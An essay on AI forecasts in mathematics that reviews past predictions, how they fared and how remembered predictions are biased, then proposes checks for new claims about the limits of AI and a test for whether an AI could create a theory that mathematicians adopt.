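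Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and the machine proves a certain theorem in 20 percent of its attempts. Someone publishes a new lemma, and after its yearly update the machine proves the theorem in 60 percent of its attempts. The theorem is now within the horizon, and the lemma's author gets credit for that. On this measure, a proof that nobody has read counts as progress if it helps the machine prove more.

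This is more precise than counting papers, but it would be hard to do. To remove a theorem from the machine's knowledge, its operators would have to remove the theorem and every later paper that uses or discusses it from the training data, then retrain the model. The measure would also not count explanations that help people but not the machine. Runge accepts this because papers would provide those explanations, and calls the whole idea speculative.

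Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 took a middle position. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof "should supplement existing mathematical practice", and that departments reconsider how they value different kinds of scholarly work. Mathematicians could then rely on a proof checked in Lean to establish that a theorem is true, and departments could still reward the people who explain it.

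A comparison between people and machines has to apply the same standard to both. The Riemann hypothesis is solved if a problem counts as solved once reliable checkers have accepted a formal proof. If one person must be able to take in the entire proof, the hypothesis is not yet solved, but by that standard neither is the classification of finite simple groups, which people proved over thousands of pages that no one person can take in.

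## How past predictions fared, and how to judge a new claim

People have been predicting what computers will achieve in mathematics for almost 70 years. Many of the predictions had dates, so we can compare them with what happened. The best-known ones from the 1950s were too optimistic about what computers would do and how soon, while most of those from the 2020s were too pessimistic.

### Simon, Newell and the Lighthill report

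In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, write music that critics valued, and "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". They published the predictions the following year, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them.

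They had some evidence for this, since their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic. But people had already proved all of those theorems. In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, and according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, no computer took the world title until 1997.

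When the prediction about a theorem came true depends on what "important" means. If the 1996 proof about Robbins algebras counts, it came true 29 years late. A newspaper report from that year, which Dean and Naibo quote, called it a major proof that people would have called creative if a human had thought of it. But Dean and Naibo do not think mathematicians would usually consider such questions significant. By their standard, the prediction came true in 2026, 59 years late. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount a 1958 complaint by the mathematician Richard Bellman that also applies to "important". He said it was irresponsible to talk of machines that think, learn and create without carefully stating what the words meant.

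James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI research mentioned letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s. Some expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was sceptical, and neither prediction came true. He blamed the combinatorial explosion for the failures of the programs of his time. This was a good explanation, but it did not show that every later program would search in the same way.

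### Forecasts for the MATH benchmark

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid forecasters to predict AI's progress on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022 and more than 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic about 2025.

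The actual result for June 2022 was 50.3 percent, according to *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the contest. The model that achieved it came out on the day the forecasts were due, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier, though they would still have been wrong about 2025. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which put the chance of a score above 50.3 percent even by 2026 at only about one in four.

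The forecasters overestimated progress on a test of recognizing images altered to mislead the program. Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

Later forecasts for benchmarks were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted the MATH score for the following June, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that he slightly overestimated it. A later survey asked 421 people to predict FrontierMath scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The respondents were not typical, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Still, it seems possible to predict a benchmark score about a year ahead if recent scores are available.

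### Forecasts for research mathematics

Predictions about research were much less accurate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. For each task, about 250 of them estimated when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined forecast gave an even chance of reaching that point within 22 years (by about 2045) for proving theorems worthy of top journals, and within 27 years (by about 2050) for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Problem.

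The unit distance disproof appeared in May 2026. Gowers wrote in his comments for Alon and colleagues that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September.

An even chance by 2050 leaves some chance of earlier success. If the chance of success were the same every year, a 50 percent chance over 27 years would mean about a 7 percent chance in the first three. So the researchers thought what happened was unlikely, but did not rule it out. Their answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked when machines would outperform people at every task, half of the group had to give a probability for certain years, and the other half a year for certain probabilities. The first half's estimate was 34 years and the second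 half's was 17.

Experts on AI, industry and policy were somewhat more optimistic by 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median estimate of about 20 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2030, and 60 percent by 2040. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster on the project, gave 40 percent for 2030 but only 2 percent for 2027. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the 2027 figure is low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognizes a solution. An AI system had a Navier–Stokes proof in 2026, but the proof cannot qualify until at least the autumn of 2028, so Mayland's 2 percent will probably still count as an excellent forecast.

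Mayland gave a lot of weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. The timing was about right, but OpenAI rather than DeepMind published a proof.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly everyone. In July 2025 Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. A year later, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and a few days before the proof appeared, in 2035. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, adds that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many Metaculus users do not update old forecasts,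 so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035. When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude answered 0.05 percent and called any figure above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated.

The table compares the expected dates with the actual ones.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected by | Happened in | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
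| Computer proves an important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 or 2026 | 29 or 59 years too early |
| AI scores over 50 percent on MATH | 2021 | 2025 | 2022 | 3 years too late |
| AI proves theorems worthy of top journals | 2023 | 2045 | 2026 | 19 years too late |
| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Problem | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |
| Someone settles the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2035 | November 2026 | 9 years too late |

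### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, that AI would not be able to write outstanding research papers on its own by 2030. Litt would pay $750 if he lost and receive $250 if he won. Those odds make sense only for someone who thinks the chance of losing is below 25 percent.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The papers had to be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals* was publishing in 2025. The AI would get no detailed mathematical guidance and could use $100,000 of computing per paper. The deadline was March 2030, and Litt himself would be the judge.

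By February 2026, Litt had written, "I now expect to lose this bet" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in August, after OpenAI published its ten results. He told the magazine *Be Giant* that the event "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon (*Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*).

Litt said he had made two mistakes. He had expected progress to be slower, because models in 2025 knew an enormous amount of mathematics but lacked other skills that mathematicians need. Some of those skills turned out to be easier to acquire than he thought, and others unnecessary. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. In August he thought AI's best work still covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

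### Why remembered predictions are a biased sample

We remember failed predictions much better than successful ones, so this history can make people who doubt machines seem wrong more often than they are. Suppose sceptics make 100 predictions that machines will not do something within ten years, and 80 of them are correct. If writers mention half of the failures and only one in 20 of the successes, readers will hear about ten failures and four successes, which makes the failure rate seem to be 71 percent instead of 20 percent.

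Hardly anyone now mentions *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question that Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa posted. Forecasters gave a 1 percent chance of a solution before July 2025, and it did not happen. People who win bets are also quick to say so. Eight minutes after Aaronson posted about the Riemann proof, a reader commented to remind another reader of a one-penny bet they had made on it.

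The choice of which predictions to grade can make optimists look bad too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five, and only the prediction of an AI gold medal at the IMO was correct. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Over the same period, the researchers in the 2023 survey were much too cautious about mathematics.

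Undated predictions are also hard to judge, because waiting can settle them in only one direction. If someone claims that machines will never do something, a machine can prove them wrong by doing it, but only a theorem could prove them right. A prediction that machines will do it some day can be confirmed by waiting but not refuted. According to Quanta Magazine, the logician Paul Cohen reportedly made such a prediction in the 1970s, that computers would replace mathematicians "at some unspecified future time". If we count only the undated predictions that time has settled, the sceptics will always have been wrong and the optimists right, whatever machines can do.

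The record of AI's successes has a similar bias, because researchers rarely write papers about attempts that made no progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 mentions of named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. According to the papers, 103 of the problems were still open and 93 had partial solutions, which leaves 521, or 73 percent. By contrast, OpenAI published results on about 9 percent of the problems it tried for its October release.

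An essay in Boston Review parodies a careless use of the record: people said that AI could never solve Go, AI solved Go, mathematics is also a game, and so AI will solve mathematics. This is a bad argument because a past failure of scepticism is relevant only if the earlier sceptics had similar reasons. Someone who doubted that computers would master Go because there are too many positions to search made the same mistake as someone who doubts AI mathematics because there are too many possible proofs. Someone who doubts it because mathematics has no fixed rules for what is interesting has a different argument.

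The record therefore supports only a rough base rate. Since 2021, forecasts about mathematics that looked more than a year ahead have mostly been too cautious. But there are few of them, and they are not independent. The 2023 survey, the Metaculus forecasts and Litt's bet all underestimated the same improvement in 2025 and 2026, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. These errors are a good reason to doubt a confident claim that AI will not achieve something within ten years, especially if its only support is that AI has not done it yet. They don't show how soon AI will achieve it, and they have no bearing on a theorem.

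### Turing on what machines "never" do

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* discusses claims that a machine will never do certain things, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new. Turing noted that people usually offered no argument for these claims, and he thought most of them came from induction. People had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines have to be like that. Turing thought many of these machines' limitations came from their small memory.

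He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Their observations are correct, but they have seen only a small part of the world.

In 2020, Buzzard remarked that computers had never solved a hard problem on their own. That was a fair summary of the machines people had seen, but using it as a prediction assumes that future machines will be like past ones in this respect. This is a poor assumption about AI, because developers study what their models fail at and try to fix it.

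Turing's point applies to successes as well, because one proof, however impressive, is a small sample from which to predict another. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's implied chance that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50. Mowshowitz thinks 5 percent was too low but calls the rise an overreaction.

### When a test may change

A sceptic whose claim fails can replace it with a harder one. Aaronson (2026) called this a "neverending shell game" in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written in September 2026, a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. In his account, people say nobody ever denied that AI could do what it has just done, though some of them had, and then name something it hasn't done yet. He recalls that 20 years earlier, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to start worrying was when AI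 solved a Millennium Problem. His own test is to imagine what he would have concluded if the news had reached him in 2006.

The complaint about changing the test is fair when the only reason for the change is that a machine has passed. But a test can also turn out to be a poor measure. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. It was therefore reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence, although anyone who had said that no computer would beat the champion was still wrong.

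Some mathematicians have reasons of this sort for caring less about proofs. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that theorems were always "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls research in which everything else followed more or less naturally once the definitions were right. Both give reasons why counting theorems could miss what matters, and those reasons would be just as good if AI had proved nothing. They also apply to people, and imply that a mathematician with many theorems may have contributed less than one with a single good definition.

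Litt's bet is a good example of how to change a test honestly. He learned that writing an *Annals* paper indicates less about a model's general ability than he had assumed. He conceded the bet before explaining what he thought AI still lacked, although he could have used what he learned to argue that the bet no longer measured anything important.

A weaker reason for changing a test is that the problem must have been easier than it looked. This may be true of some problems, such as the unit distance conjecture, for which Gowers thought a few hints might have been enough. But the claim needs evidence beyond the machine's success, or it could be used to dismiss any result. In May 2026 Gowers bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss in this way, and the autumn's results support him.

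### Six checks for a new claim

The following checks help to judge a claim that some mathematics is beyond AI.

1. Are all four parts of the claim stated: the achievement, the machines, the people and the strength of "cannot"? If one is missing, its defender can change it later.
2. Does the theorem cited cover the actual task? The theorem about TC⁰, for example, covers a transformer that answers immediately, not one that writes a long chain of thought.
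3. Does it bind people equally? If so, the claim may be true but gives people no advantage.
4. Does it survive tools, search and checking? A limit on a single answer from a bare network may not apply to a system that can try again and use Lean.
5. Was a refuting result named in advance? If not, ask for one before discussing the evidence.
6. How have similar arguments fared? Compare claims that have the same reasoning, not just the same conclusion.

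A result that would refute a claim is much harder to explain away if it was named in advance. Häggström notes that in 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. If AI does prove it, nobody can say that the hypothesis became a test only afterwards. First Proof did something similar on a small scale by fixing its problems in advance, with a one-week deadline for the first ten. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google's about six, more than Litt had expected.

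A claim can fail some of these checks and still be true. An argument can be correct even if its author never said what result would refute it, or if its type is too new to have a track record. The checks show which part of a claim needs more support.

### Can a machine decide every Diophantine equation?

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers, which may be negative. Some are easy to settle. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, and x² + y² = 3 has none, because the only squares up to 3 are 0 and 1. Others are very hard. For decades nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 33 had a solution, until Andrew Booker found one by computer in 2019. Each of its three numbers has 16 digits. Earlier, smaller searches had found no solution, but that didn't show whether one existed.

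The claim is that no machine can correctly decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Here "machine" means any computer that a Turing machine can simulate, and "can" means "can in principle". People are not part of the claim.

A theorem covers exactly this task. Martin Davis, Julia Robinson, Yuri Matiyasevich and Hilary Putnam, the same Putnam who criticized Lucas, showed that we can translate the behaviour of any program into a Diophantine equation. Take a program that looks for a way to write n as a product of two numbers greater than 1, and stops if it finds one. It stops exactly when

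n = (x + 2)(y + 2)

has a solution in which x and y are 0 or more. For n = 15 the solution is x = 1, y = 3, and for n = 7 there is none. (To allow only numbers from 0 up, we can replace each unknown with a sum of four squares, since every such number is one.) The theorem states that a similar translation exists for every program, although the equations are usually much more complicated. A machine that could decide every equation could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

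The theorem applies to people too, unless they can do something that no computer can, which nobody has shown. No person has a method that works for every equation either. Tools such as proof checkers and search programs don't help, because a Turing machine can simulate them too. An algorithm with a proof that it always works would refute the theorem, but if ordinary mathematics is consistent, nobody will ever find one.

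Similar theorems have held up well. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a ruler and compass can divide every angle into three equal parts, and nobody has found one since. But predictions about particular problems based on such theorems have fared badly. The theorem about Diophantine equations doesn't prevent a machine from solving any particular equation, or whole families of them. For example, if an equation has one unknown and a non-zero constant term, any solution must divide the constant, so a program can test each divisor. The claim about all Diophantine equations is true, but it gives no reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines.

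### Will an AI create a theory that mathematicians adopt?

The claim that no AI will ever create a theory that mathematicians adopt is much less clear. "Theory" could mean a single useful definition or a subject as large as Galois theory. "Adopt" could mean that a few specialists cite it or that universities teach it. The claim also leaves open whether a theory counts if an AI system developed it with a mathematician's help.

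No theorem supports the claim that AI cannot outpace human mathematics. Klainerman's arguments about models' training data and rewards describe real difficulties, but they do not prove the claim. Tools such as Lean only partly address these difficulties, because Lean cannot check whether a definition is useful.

The claim also sets a standard that very few people meet. When Litt asked whether a language model could invent schemes or perfectoid spaces, two of the most influential concepts in modern geometry, he added, "Could I? Could you?" If most mathematicians never create a theory that others adopt, an AI system's failure to do so would not show that it is worse than most of them.

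Similar claims that machines cannot be original have a mixed record. AI has refuted those about solving famous problems, but it is too early to judge those about theories. The new claim does not include a result that would refute it, so one possible test follows.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dates | The theory must be public by 31 December 2029. The judges decide on 31 December 2034. |
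| Machine | Any AI system with any software. People may choose the field but may not supply the definitions or the main questions, and the developer must keep a complete record. |
| Theory | New definitions, with general theorems about them, that apply to more than one problem. |
| Adoption | At least 20 papers from five or more research groups with no link to the developer use the theory in proofs. At least one paper must answer an older question or greatly shorten a known proof. |
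| Judges | Five specialists. Each side names two before the test starts, and those four choose the fifth. A pass needs four votes. |

The two dates are separate because mathematicians need time to adopt a theory, and a single deadline would be unfair to anything published shortly before it. The panel resembles the one in the forecasting question about Millennium Problems, where five specialists judge whether the AI's contribution was original and important. Letting one side be the only judge worked for Litt and Besiroglu only because Litt was willing to decide against himself.

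AI systems could write hundreds of papers that use an AI's theory, so the judges should count a paper only if a mathematician confirms that they chose the theory because it was useful. Mathematicians might also ignore a good theory because a machine produced it, which would bias the result in the other direction. To reduce this bias, a journal could publish proposals by people and AI systems side by side and wait two years before revealing which are which.

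The numbers 20 and five are arbitrary, so the organizers should first apply the same rules to concepts people introduced in the past. Perfectoid spaces, which Peter Scholze introduced in 2011, would easily have passed within five years. Galois's theory would have failed because his main paper took too long to appear in print. Vertical amplification would fail as it stands because it is a method and not a theory.

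This comparison would also show how many theories an AI system should be allowed to propose. Suppose one human proposal in 1,000 passes. If an AI system is as good as people and makes 500 proposals, there is about a 61 percent chance that none will pass. It would need about 3,000 proposals for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The judges would have to consider only those that enough mathematicians had used.

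If a theory passes, the claim that no AI will create one is false. If none passes after a few thousand proposals, that would be good evidence that AI systems of the 2020s were worse than people at creating theories, and it would count against Tsimerman's prediction that AI will soon be superhuman at inventing definitions. It would not rule out a later system succeeding. Anyone who thinks adoption is a poor way to judge a theory should propose a better measure before the test starts.
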